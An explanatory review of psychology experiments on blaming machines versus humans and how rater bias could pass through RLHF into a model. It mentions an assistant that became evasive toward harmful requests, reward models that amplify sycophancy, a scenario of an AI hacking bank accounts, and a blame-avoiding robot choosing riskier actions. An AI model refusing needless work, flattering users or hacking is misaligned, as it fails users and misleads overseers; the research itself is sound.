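# Asymmetric blame toward machines and the human feedback that trains them

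## How does human feedback train a model, and where could blame enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an answer good but can find people who recognize a good one. These people, called raters, are usually paid. In psychology experiments, people have judged an act by a machine differently from the same act by a human, sometimes more harshly and sometimes less. If raters do the same, the difference could enter the training data and change what the model learns. No experiment appears to have traced this effect all the way from the rater to the finished model.

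Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to a user who asked how to replace a light switch at home. One answer gives the steps, starting with turning off the power and checking that the wires are dead. The other warns that electrical work is dangerous and recommends an electrician. The first is more useful but slightly risky, since some readers will skip the check. If a handy neighbor had written it, the rater might have picked it without much thought. But the rater knows that a machine wrote both answers, so they may hesitate and pick the second. The worry is that this hesitation, repeated over thousands of comparisons, would train the model to give overly cautious answers.

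### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The first step is to collect comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the answers from best to worst. Each ranking is then split into pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The preference data is the record of which answer ranked higher in each pair. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in the set may be wrong.

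In the second step, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Suppose the light-switch instructions score 2 and the advice to call an electrician scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, which means that about 73 of 100 raters should choose the instructions. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only the difference. Training runs this calculation in reverse, adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose the instructions, the best-fitting difference is one point, and if only 50 did, it is zero.

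The formula holds up reasonably well in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's early work on its assistant, compares the predicted probabilities with people's actual choices. The two matched closely for reward models trained only on judgments of helpfulness. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

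The third step is to train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can push the model toward strange text that happens to score well, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each answer, the quantity to maximize was

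score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model).

A small β lets the model move far from where it began to increase its reward, which amounts to high optimization pressure, while a large β keeps it close. No rater looks at the answers during this step. The reward model scores them instead, on prompts that the raters may never have seen, and it will apply any general preference for caution it learned from a few thousand comparisons to all of those prompts.

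### Blame, wrongness, norms and quality

Suppose the user follows the instructions, skips the check and gets a shock. An experimenter could ask people how much blame the assistant deserves (a blame judgment), how wrong it was to give the instructions (a wrongness judgment), or whether an assistant should give strangers wiring instructions at all (a norm judgment). People can make a norm judgment before anyone has done anything. The experimenter could also ask how good the answer was, or whether it was better than the other one. This quality rating is the only one of the four judgments that RLHF normally collects for the reward model.

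The first three differ in what goes into them. Blame is the most complex in the framework that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) adopt in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. It depends on the degree of harm, the agent's part in causing it, the agent's intentions and reasons, and whether the agent could have prevented it. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) compared these factors directly and found that judgments of wrongness and permissibility rested mainly on the agent's mental states, whereas blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused the harm. In a recent review, *Mental states*, Kupfer et al. (2026) likewise conclude that different kinds of moral judgment weigh mental states and outcomes differently.

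Someone who doubts that a machine has intentions may be unsure whether to call its act wrong, but may still blame it because it plainly caused the damage. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. They had 195 students read about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless it was switched to a track where it would kill one. In some versions a railway worker made the decision, and in others an AI program did. On a 100-point scale, students' blame averaged 44 for the AI and 32 for the human. The researchers found no significant difference in ratings of wrongness or permissibility, so they would have reported no asymmetry if they had asked only about wrongness.

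However, a clear result on one measure and an unclear result on the other do not prove that the two measures diverge. That would take a direct test of one gap against the other. There is also evidence that people do not separate the concepts as neatly as theorists do. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* predicted that the type of question would affect people's final answers but found no significant effect. One possible reason it gives is that each participant answered both types of question and may have merged them.

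The gap between blame and a rater's ranking is wider. A rater sees an answer before anyone has acted on it. Nobody has received a shock, so the rater can only imagine the harm and its causal link to the answer, both of which weigh heavily in a blame judgment. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

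Blame is also directed at an agent, while raters rank texts. A rater could think a machine would deserve heavy blame for a shock and still find its instructions the better answer. Another rater might blame machines no more than people but rank the instructions last because they think machines should not give electrical advice. An experiment that finds more blame for machines, or equal blame, therefore does not show whether raters mark down machines' answers.

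### The four links

For blame toward machines to distort a model's training, four things must hold:

1. Raters know or assume that a machine wrote the answers.
2. That knowledge changes how they judge the answers.
3. The change alters which answer they choose.
4. Training turns the altered choices into altered behavior.

If any one of these is false, the claim fails, however strong the evidence for the other three.

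It is easiest to establish whether the raters knew that a machine wrote the replies. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two of its replies at each turn, so they almost certainly knew. OpenAI's case is a little less clear. For one task, on toxic text, the company told labelers that they were evaluating its AI models. In the instructions for its main evaluation, it referred only to text outputs and told labelers to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". Some labelers may have pictured a human employee. Where all the raters know that the replies come from a machine, the data include no comparison group who believed they came from a person, so any effect of that knowledge is hard to detect from the data alone.

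It is unsettled whether knowing that a machine is responsible makes people judge more harshly or more leniently. The literature review in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites two findings about driving. In one, people blamed the automated member of a human-machine team less when both had erred. In the other, they blamed automated drivers more in all the situations tested. If raters are lenient toward machines, the effect in the light-switch example reverses, and raters choose risky answers more often than they would if the same answers appeared under a human name.

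Raters can also change their judgment without changing their choice. In the earlier example, the risky instructions score 2 and the cautious answer scores 1. If knowing the source takes half a point off only the instructions, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the share of raters who choose them falls from 73 percent to 62. Most raters still prefer the instructions, but the reward model learns a smaller advantage for them. If the deduction is 1.5 points, the share drops to 38 percent and the reward model ranks the cautious answer higher. Deducting the same amount from both answers has no effect, because the difference between their scores stays the same. An individual rater who likes the instructions enough will choose them despite feeling uneasy, and the recorded choice will not reflect that unease.

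Even mild unease can matter, depending on how developers process raters' choices. Anthropic's interface let workers state how strongly they preferred one reply. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and treated the rest equally. Under such a rule, if unease weakens a rater's clear preference for the instructions to a faint one, the comparison drops out of the dataset, even though the rater still prefers them.

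The step from raters' choices to a model's behavior has the best support. According to Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022), the company's earlier assistant had become evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. This does not show that the crowdworkers preferred caution because the speaker was a machine. They may have wanted a human assistant to refuse as well.

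In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. They proved that, under idealized conditions, if raters are biased toward agreeable answers by a suitable measure, the resulting reward model favors agreement, and that training against it makes the trained model more agreeable, at least under light optimization pressure. They also tested public reward models on questions that contained a user's mistake. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The study did not examine blame, but the proof that rater bias carries over to the reward model applies to any trait of an answer, including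 caution.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this reaches a current commercial model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't rely on raters' opinions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and reveal little about how they do it. Many developers also use AI models in place of human raters for some comparisons, and Lambert notes that the proportion of human to AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. A bias peculiar to human raters would matter less as humans do less of the rating, unless the AI raters have learned it from them.

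### Distortion from what?

Calling feedback distorted assumes that it departs from a correct standard, and people dispute that assumption. The obvious standard is the judgment the same rater would have made if a human had written the answer, but some people think machines should meet a different standard from humans. If they are right, the rater who rejects the light-switch instructions has reported a sound preference, and a model that becomes more cautious in response has learned what it should.

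The developer's written instructions offer another, more practical standard. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers that being truthful and harmless usually mattered more than being helpful. It made an exception where one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. The instructions did not specify whether home wiring is high-stakes. If it is, labelers should prefer the cautious answer. But when the same labelers produced the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, and by that rule they should prefer the light-switch instructions either way. Whether a choice is correct can therefore depend on the phase of the project. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and its researchers later agreed with the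 workers' choices only about 63 percent of the time. Without detailed rules, it is hard to tell a biased choice from an honest difference of opinion.

More fundamentally, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters have a preference to distort. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. On unfamiliar or value-laden questions, people often form an opinion on the spot from whatever cues are available. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm judgments, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of the prompts. They accept that raters have real preferences where one answer is clearly better. The light-switch pair has no clearly better answer, so knowing that a machine is speaking may be one of the cues from which the rater forms a preference, rather than something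 that distorts an earlier one.

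## Do people blame a robot and a human differently for the same choice in a dilemma?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question with a story about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman is inspecting the rail switches when he notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill them. If he switches it to a long side rail, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will kill a miner working there in a headset that blocks out noise. Some participants read this version, while others read the same story with "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in place of the repairman.

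Bertram Malle and colleagues introduced the story in 2015, in the first study to directly compare people's moral judgments of a human and a robot. They ran two online experiments with 316 people in total, and asked about permissibility, wrongness and blame. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, by Scheutz and Malle, gives the average blame on a 100-point scale. The repairman got 60 for switching the train and 12 for leaving it alone, while the robot got 40 and 29. So people blamed the robot less than the man for killing one person, and more for letting four die. Judgments of wrongness followed the same pattern in one of the experiments. Among participants who judged the man, 49 percent thought it wrong to switch the train and 15 percent thought it wrong not to. For the robot, the figures were 13 and 30 percent.

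The researchers concluded that people expect robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many. The question about permissibility tested that expectation most directly but gave it the weakest support. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalyzed the answers of 127 participants and found that 74 percent had called the switch permissible for the robot and 65 percent for the human. Chance could easily produce a gap that size in such a small group.

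### Repeating the experiment

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings to the story to test whether the robot's looks mattered. The agent was a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI. In an experiment with 633 participants, people blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving the train alone than for switching it, but blamed the man more for switching it. Although the text described both robots in the same words, people blamed the humanoid one in much the same pattern as the man.

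Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that a human-like appearance encourages people to treat a robot as they would a human. The evidence is thin, because a direct comparison of the mechanical and humanoid robots was inconclusive. People's responses to the mechanical robot differed from their responses to the man, while their responses to the humanoid robot didn't. But if appearance made no difference, a gap between the two robots at least as large as the one observed would still turn up about one time in nine.

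A repeat of the experiment with 941 people did not show the pattern. Participants blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting, by 18 points for the man and 13 for the mechanical robot. In a final experiment with 423 people, the agent instead had to open a chute so that a heavy cart fell onto the tracks and slowed the train. The pattern reappeared, but the evidence for it was borderline. For the version without pictures, the reported p-value of 0.031 matches a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The version with a picture of the mechanical robot gave 0.08.

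Komatsu and colleagues took the story to Japan. They expected views on what a robot may do to vary between cultures, and blame to vary less, because blame depends on how people reason about causes and intentions. They first gave a translation of the switch story to Japanese adults, 503 of whom gave usable answers. Then they gave a chute story to people in both countries and analyzed the judgments of 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans. These are the average blame ratings from the studies that give all four figures:

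| Experiment | Human acts | Human does not act | Robot acts | Robot does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues (2015) | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, switch, mechanical robot | 48 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, text only | 53 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute, mechanical robot | 50 | 32 | 34 | 39 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 38 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
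| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, both countries | 41 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

In every row of the table, people blamed the robot more than the human for not acting, by about 4 to 17 points. The results for acting were less consistent. In the 2015 and 2016 experiments, the robot got 16 to 27 points less blame than the human for acting, and in most of them this difference was the larger part of the asymmetry. In the 2021 experiments, the robot no longer got less blame for acting. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of American studies, with more than 3,000 participants, in which blame for humans and robots differed only when they did not act. The extra blame for a robot that does not act therefore seems to be the more reliable part of the original finding, though the table leaves out the one experiment that failed to replicate it.

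The difference is small. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In the two-country chute experiment, the robot got 23.7 points of blame for not acting and the human got 14.3. The spread was about 26 points, so d is 9.4 / 26, or 0.36. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who judged the robot would have given more blame than a randomly chosen person who judged the human about 60 percent of the time. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

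The overall asymmetry, or how much the human–robot gap depends on whether the agent acts, averaged d = 0.25 in the large American series. It was 0.18 in the Japanese switch experiment and 0.15 in the chute experiment. In the chute experiment, Americans showed a smaller gap for inaction (0.24) than the Japanese (0.42), and the American result alone was not statistically significant. Two other American samples that read a chute story showed gaps of 0.42 and 0.43, so the weak result may reflect sample size rather than a real difference between the countries.

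Komatsu and colleagues found a larger gap, of nearly 17 points (d = 0.53), among people who had said it was permissible to open the chute and then learned that the agent had not done so. They argue that blame for inaction is most meaningful in this group because its members see inaction as breaking a norm. But people can think an act is permissible without thinking it is required. Participants also answered the permissibility question after learning whether the agent was a robot, so the type of agent may have affected who was in the group as well as how they assigned blame. The estimate for all participants (d = 0.36) is therefore safer.

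The asymmetry in wrongness has not replicated reliably. Malle and Scheutz found no reliable difference in any of their three experiments, and they write that their laboratory usually sees a weak effect or none. Americans in the chute experiment also judged permissibility similarly for the two agents, with 55 percent allowing the robot to act and 57 percent the human. Japanese participants were more permissive toward the robot, by 51 percent to 40, and by 65 to 55 in the switch story. Research on self-driving cars mostly agrees with the American result. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies of road-accident dilemmas in which people seemed to want much the same decision from a machine as from a human driver.

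A rater comparing two answers probably judges something closer to permissibility than to blame, and can do so even while believing that machines can't be blamed. People also find permissibility easier to apply to a machine. In Malle and Scheutz's experiments, 23 to 36 percent of participants explained their answers by rejecting the artificial agent as a target of blame. They said that it lacked moral capacities or that its programmers were responsible, a possibility examined directly in a 2026 version of the mine story. Many of them set the blame slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average blame rating for reasons unrelated to its decision. In the chute experiment of Komatsu and colleagues, fewer than 5 percent raised such objections when explaining what was permissible.

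### When the victim's death is the means

In most versions of the story, the single miner's death is a side effect. The side rail slows the train, and the four would survive even if he weren't there. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that the train slows because it hits him, making his death the means of saving the others. People usually find that harder to accept.

With this version, the difference between human and robot disappeared. Among 199 Americans, 36 percent thought it wrong to divert the train and 16 percent thought it wrong not to, whichever agent they judged first. Blame averaged 42 points for acting and 22 for not acting, again with no difference between the agents. Zhang and colleagues, whose student participants blamed an AI program more than a railway worker, compared the usual trolley dilemma with the footbridge dilemma, where stopping the trolley requires pushing someone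 off a bridge into its path. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants judged the AI and the human alike for pushing the person.

The mine experiment can't establish that people hold robots and humans to the same rule when killing is the means of saving others, because Scheutz and Malle changed the wording as well as the victim's role. In their version, the agent must decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". Malle and Scheutz tested the same phrase in 2016, in a story where the death was still a side effect, and that wording alone removed the asymmetry in blame. The sample was also small, with about 50 people reading each version, so the experiment would more often than not miss a gap of the size found in the two-country chute experiment.

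In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary trolley case, participants blamed the AI more than the human for diverting the trolley and considered the act less permissible for the AI. This result is harder to reconcile with the mine studies, in which Malle's group has found either less blame for a robot that acts or the same amount. Zhang and colleagues' agent was a program and not a robot, which may matter because in 2016 people judged the stationary AI in roughly the same pattern as the man. But a similar pattern would not produce the extra blame that Zhang and colleagues found, and no experiment has isolated the reason for it.

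Scheutz and Malle also had participants judge both agents in the same situation, one after the other, and noticed that the order affected their judgments. Of those who judged the human first, 14 percent thought it wrong of him to let the train run on, compared with 35 percent of those who had just judged a robot that did the same. The researchers suggest that judging the robot first led people to hold the human to a higher standard. If comparisons shift people's standards this easily, results from people who judge both a human and a machine may not apply to raters, who normally see only machine answers.

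### Dilemmas with two ways to act

The mine train dilemma is a flawed test of what people want from machines because saving more lives always requires acting, while sparing the one person always means doing nothing. People who blame a robot for leaving the train alone might want robots to save the most lives, or they might dislike a robot that does nothing.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) removed the option of doing nothing. In its story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the pair who caused the accident, but not both. The paper reports eight studies, made up of seven experiments with 3,752 people in total and a public web survey with about 19,000 respondents.

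In an experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their moral approval on a seven-point scale. They rated the robot a full point higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the two motorboaters (d = 0.60), which is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply wanted robots to save as many lives as possible. For the human lifeguard, the difference was a third of a point and not statistically significant.

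Two follow-ups varied the robot. In one, an android that could think for itself got less approval for saving the culpable pair than a human or a simple programmed drone did. In the other, the researchers swapped the descriptions, giving the drone the independent mind and the android the fixed program, and people penalized both machines for that choice. People in these follow-ups did not judge the android like a human despite its human-like body, whereas people in the 2016 mine experiments judged the humanoid robot much like the man. The studies differ in many other ways, including the question people were asked, so appearance alone may not explain the conflict.

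The effect is also less general than these results suggest. When the choice was between saving the fisherman and saving one drunk motorboater instead of two, 446 English-speaking participants strongly preferred saving the fisherman and judged humans and robots about the same. The survey on the website of Finland's public broadcaster had the most lopsided ratings. Respondents rated the robot's choice at 6.3 out of 7 when it saved the fisherman and 2.9 when it saved the drunk pair. When the collision was an accident, the ratings were 4.9 and 5.1. These ratings measure how much people care about innocence when a robot chooses, but the survey didn't include a human lifeguard, so we can't tell whether they care more than they would if a human chose.

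When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, the pattern reversed, and participants preferred that the robot save two people rather than one. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever moral rule stands out in the situation, and that the robot loses the most approval when it makes the worst available choice. The robot's disadvantage was small overall. In the three largest experiments, each with more than 800 people, the average difference between human and robot was equivalent to a d of roughly 0.16 to 0.24, close to the asymmetry in the mine studies.

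Their rule doesn't explain the mine studies very well. In the chute experiment, people blamed agents far more for acting than for holding back, so acting was the worse choice by that measure. Yet the robot's extra blame came when it held back. The mismatch may arise because approval and blame are different measures. If that isn't the reason, people seem to object particularly to an idle robot in the mine, on top of any general strictness.

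### Omission bias, and what a machine would learn

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. It was extreme in the mine train dilemma in 2015, when people gave the repairman five times as much blame for switching the train as for leaving it alone, although leaving it alone meant three more deaths. They showed much less of this bias toward the robot, which got only 11 more points of blame for acting than for not acting, compared with 48 for the repairman. Sundvall and colleagues plausibly suggest that a machine's inaction would bother people because they may wonder why anyone gave the job to a robot that does nothing in an emergency.

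Training depends on how people compare the machine's own options. In the two-country chute experiment, the robot got 42 points of blame for acting and 24 for not acting. If a developer trained a robot on those ratings only to attract as little blame as possible, it would learn to let the four miners die, even though people blame a robot more than a human for doing so. A robot trained on the 2015 ratings would learn the same thing. The 2016 switch experiment traded the same number of lives as the other two, but a robot trained on its ratings would learn to act, because there the mechanical robot got 24 points for acting and 31 for not acting.

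The asymmetry could still change a close decision. Suppose the training also gave the robot points for the lives it saved. With the chute ratings, the robot would act if saving the four was worth more than about 19 points, the difference between the blame for its two options. If the developer instead used the blame that people gave to the human, the threshold would be about 27. A machine trained on judgments of robots would therefore intervene somewhat more readily than one trained on judgments of humans.

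If people consistently blamed the machine more for failing to act than for acting, it would learn to intervene even when it would do better not to. The implication for a language model is less clear. In the light-switch example, advising the user to call an electrician is closest to doing nothing, so a rater who disliked inaction by machines would prefer the wiring instructions. That preference would make the model less cautious, contrary to the worry that blame makes models too cautious. But giving the cautious reply is also an action, and a rater may not see it as an omission.

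Research on robots that give advice is a little closer to the case of a chatbot. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) point out that a robot advising a human coworker faces a conflict between recommending inaction, which often brings the human less blame, and recommending action, which people normally expect a robot to choose. According to Sundvall and colleagues' summary, people found the robot adviser more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended sacrificing one person to save more. When the advice was not to act, they considered human advisers more ethical and less blameworthy than robots. Both results fit the mine studies, since the robot did better by recommending action.

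In dilemmas other than the mining one, people sometimes prefer a machine that refuses to act. In a 2019 experiment that Sundvall and colleagues describe, a human pilot or an AI was ordered to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. Participants blamed the human more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for both, and they blamed the AI less than the human for disobeying. In a study of nursing, people judged robots more harshly than humans for medicating a patient by force. When the nurse refused, they judged the robot as favorably as the human or more favorably. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* takes the nursing result as evidence that people object to certain decisions by machines, not to machines making decisions.

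A machine trained on these judgments would learn to hold back. A chatbot that declines a dangerous request is arguably more like the nurse who refuses than like the robot that lets a train run on.

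## Do people blame a machine more than a human when it causes harm?

It depends on the harm. When a decision discriminates against someone, people tend to react less strongly if a machine made it than if a human did. But several studies have found that people blame a self-driving system more than a human driver for a car crash. In other cases they blame humans and machines about equally.

The answer also depends on which human researchers compare the machine with. Some choose a person who does the same thing in the machine's place, while others choose someone around it, such as its user or developer. Only the first comparison can show whether people blame machines and humans differently for the same act, but reviews of the research often list both kinds of result together.

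### Discrimination

Bigman and colleagues put their main finding in the title of a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap for three kinds of discrimination. In a case about education, people's moral response averaged 4.14 when an AI discriminated and 5.05 when a human did. The averages were 4.39 and 5.30 for age discrimination, and 4.49 and 5.28 for gender discrimination. The education gap works out at d = 0.69, nearly twice the effect size for the extra blame an idle robot received in the two-country mine experiment.

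When Hu and colleagues scored the parts of the response separately, the gap between responses to the AI and to the human was 0.44 to 0.61 points for moral cognition, and 0.95 to 1.23 points for moral emotion and moral behavior. The smaller gap, for moral cognition, is probably the better guide to what raters would do, because a rater comparing two answers gives an opinion of them and doesn't express anger or punish anyone.

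Not every study finds that people blame machines less than humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes an experiment by Hong and Williams in which an AI or a human used racist assumptions to decide whether a prisoner should get parole. Participants blamed the AI and the human equally.

When a machine causes harm, people may direct some of their outrage at those behind it instead. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people in total. In one, an AI rejected a woman for a software developer job. Depending on the version, it gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants blamed the AI about equally in all three versions, but they blamed its developer and the company that used it more when the reason was her gender. Across the three studies, the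 average effect of a discriminatory explanation on blame for the AI was close to zero.

Lima and colleagues did not test a human recruiter, so their study can't show whether people would have blamed a human more than the AI. But their results suggest how people could react mildly to a machine that discriminates even though they object strongly to what happened. If raters react the same way, they may mark down a discriminatory answer less when they know a machine wrote it, and training would then discourage such answers less. This is an inference, because the participants judged decisions, not a model's answers.

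### Self-driving cars

The clearest cases of people blaming machines more than humans involve car crashes. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports that Hong gave 248 people descriptions of car accidents in which the victim either survived or died. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and the difference was larger when the accident was more severe. Liu and Du, who studied cooperation between human drivers and automation, also found more blame for the automated driver. According to Stuart and Kneer, participants in that study also considered the automated driver's actions less acceptable.

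Other studies suggest that people blame the machine less. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, cite a study by Li and colleagues about cars that hit a pedestrian. Participants considered the AI less blameworthy than a human driver, although almost half still thought the autopilot deserved blame. Awad and colleagues found that people blame the human more when the driver and the car both make a mistake.

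Unlike an ordinary driver, the person using the car may have handed over some or all of the driving. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people held users more responsible when the car was partly autonomous, and blamed developers more when it was fully autonomous. More automation therefore seems to shift blame from the user to the developer. It doesn't follow that people would blame the car more than an ordinary driver who had the same accident.

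These studies differ in who the human was, how much of the driving the system did and what went wrong, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Hong's study is the most relevant to a blame asymmetry because it compares a machine driver with a human driver in the same accidents.

### Swapping the human and the AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI chose to do by hacking bank accounts. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses, at 80 points to the user's 42.

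The researchers then varied how much the AI decided for itself, with about 160 new participants. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, blame fell to 47 points for the AI and rose to 87 for the user. Participants also considered the user the greater cause, by 82 points to 62, although the AI carried out the theft. When the AI chose the method, it got 74 points of blame to the user's 50. In a version with still more independence, the AI wanted power, decided by itself to seek money and then hacked the banks, but the blame barely changed, at 73 points for the AI and 49 for the user.

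The user and the AI had done different things, so these results alone don't show that people blame an AI more than a human whenever the AI decides what to do. Carro and Lagnado therefore swapped the roles in another experiment, where an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table shows the average blame for a human and an AI in each role.

| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
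| Hacks the accounts as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Tells the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack the accounts to make money | 94 | 74 |

In every role, people blamed the human more than the AI, by 20 to 40 points. The gap was smallest for choosing to hack the accounts, the role in which the AI had the most freedom. The original and swapped versions were separate experiments with different participants, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. An AI ordering a human to make money is also an odd scenario, and people may have judged it differently for reasons unrelated to blame. Still, the gaps are much larger than those in the mine studies.

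In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. People then gave lower ratings to the user's part in the losses, but their ratings of the AI's part barely changed. As with the discriminatory hiring system, people held the developer responsible alongside the machine.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found instead that people blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and that this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In three studies, they gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the third study, more blame for one agent went with less for the other, whether the first was the human or the machine.

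Meier and colleagues infer that people hold machines to human standards once they see them as acting on their own. The hacking experiments don't fit that explanation very well, because people blamed the AI that chose to hack the accounts 20 points less than a human, even though it was acting on its own. Perhaps people assume a human who steals has worse motives than an AI that does, while motives matter less in a traffic accident or a medical error. Neither set of experiments tested this.

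Research on harmful speech is the closest to the chatbot case, and its results are also mixed. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Shank, DeSanti and Maninger that used real incidents, such as a Twitter bot posting hate speech. Participants in that study usually considered the AI less at fault than a human. In Kneer's study of lying, people blamed robots and humans about equally.

### The robot and the groundwater

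Stuart and Kneer connected the result of their own experiment to the training of machines. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept 513 after removing people who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read a story about a farming company. Jarvis manages the company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield, but the fertilizer pollutes the groundwater.

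The researchers varied three things:

- **The agent.** Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions.
- **Knowledge.** Jarvis either knew or did not know that the fertilizer would pollute the water.
- **The outcome.** In a dry season the pollution was severe, and many people suffered serious effects on their health. In a rainy season the rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered any.

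That makes 12 versions (3 × 2 × 2), with about 43 participants each. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. In the first version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer expected people to blame the employee most, the company less and the robot least.

Knowledge mattered far more than the type of agent. It explained about 19 percent of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22 percent in blame ratings, after removing the effects of the other factors (a measure called partial eta squared). The type of agent explained about 4 percent of the variation in blame and only 0.1 percent in wrongness, which is no detectable effect. People blamed the company about as much as the employee, so the difference in blame came from the robot.

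Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less after harm than when nobody was hurt, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. People normally blame a human at least as much for an action that turns out badly as for one that doesn't, and here participants blamed the employee and the company more after harm if Jarvis hadn't known about the pollution. When people fell ill, participants also blamed the robot clearly less than the employee or the company, whether or not it had known.

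One proposed explanation is that people who see real harm want to find a human to hold accountable. Blaming the robot might end that search too soon, so they hold back. When nobody is hurt, people don't need to hold anyone accountable and can blame the robot more freely. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Could blame train a robot to take risks?

If people blame a robot less after it does harm, a robot that learns from their blame could learn the wrong lesson. In the first version of their paper, Stuart and Kneer warned of "a real risk" that such a robot would come to prefer situations in which it knowingly ran a higher risk of harming people. In the published version, they made the warning conditional on whether the effect holds up, and predicted only that people will sometimes blame an AI less for doing more harm.

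A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people give the robot 3 points of blame if its action causes harm and 4 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of harm, the average blame the robot can expect is

expected blame = 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p.

The robot would receive an average of 3.9 points of blame for an action with a 10 percent risk of harm and 3.1 points for one with a 90 percent risk. If it aimed only to avoid blame, it would choose the more dangerous action. If the figures were reversed, so that it received 4 points when harm occurred and 3 when it didn't, its expected blame would be 3 + p, where p is the probability of harm, and it would choose the safer action.

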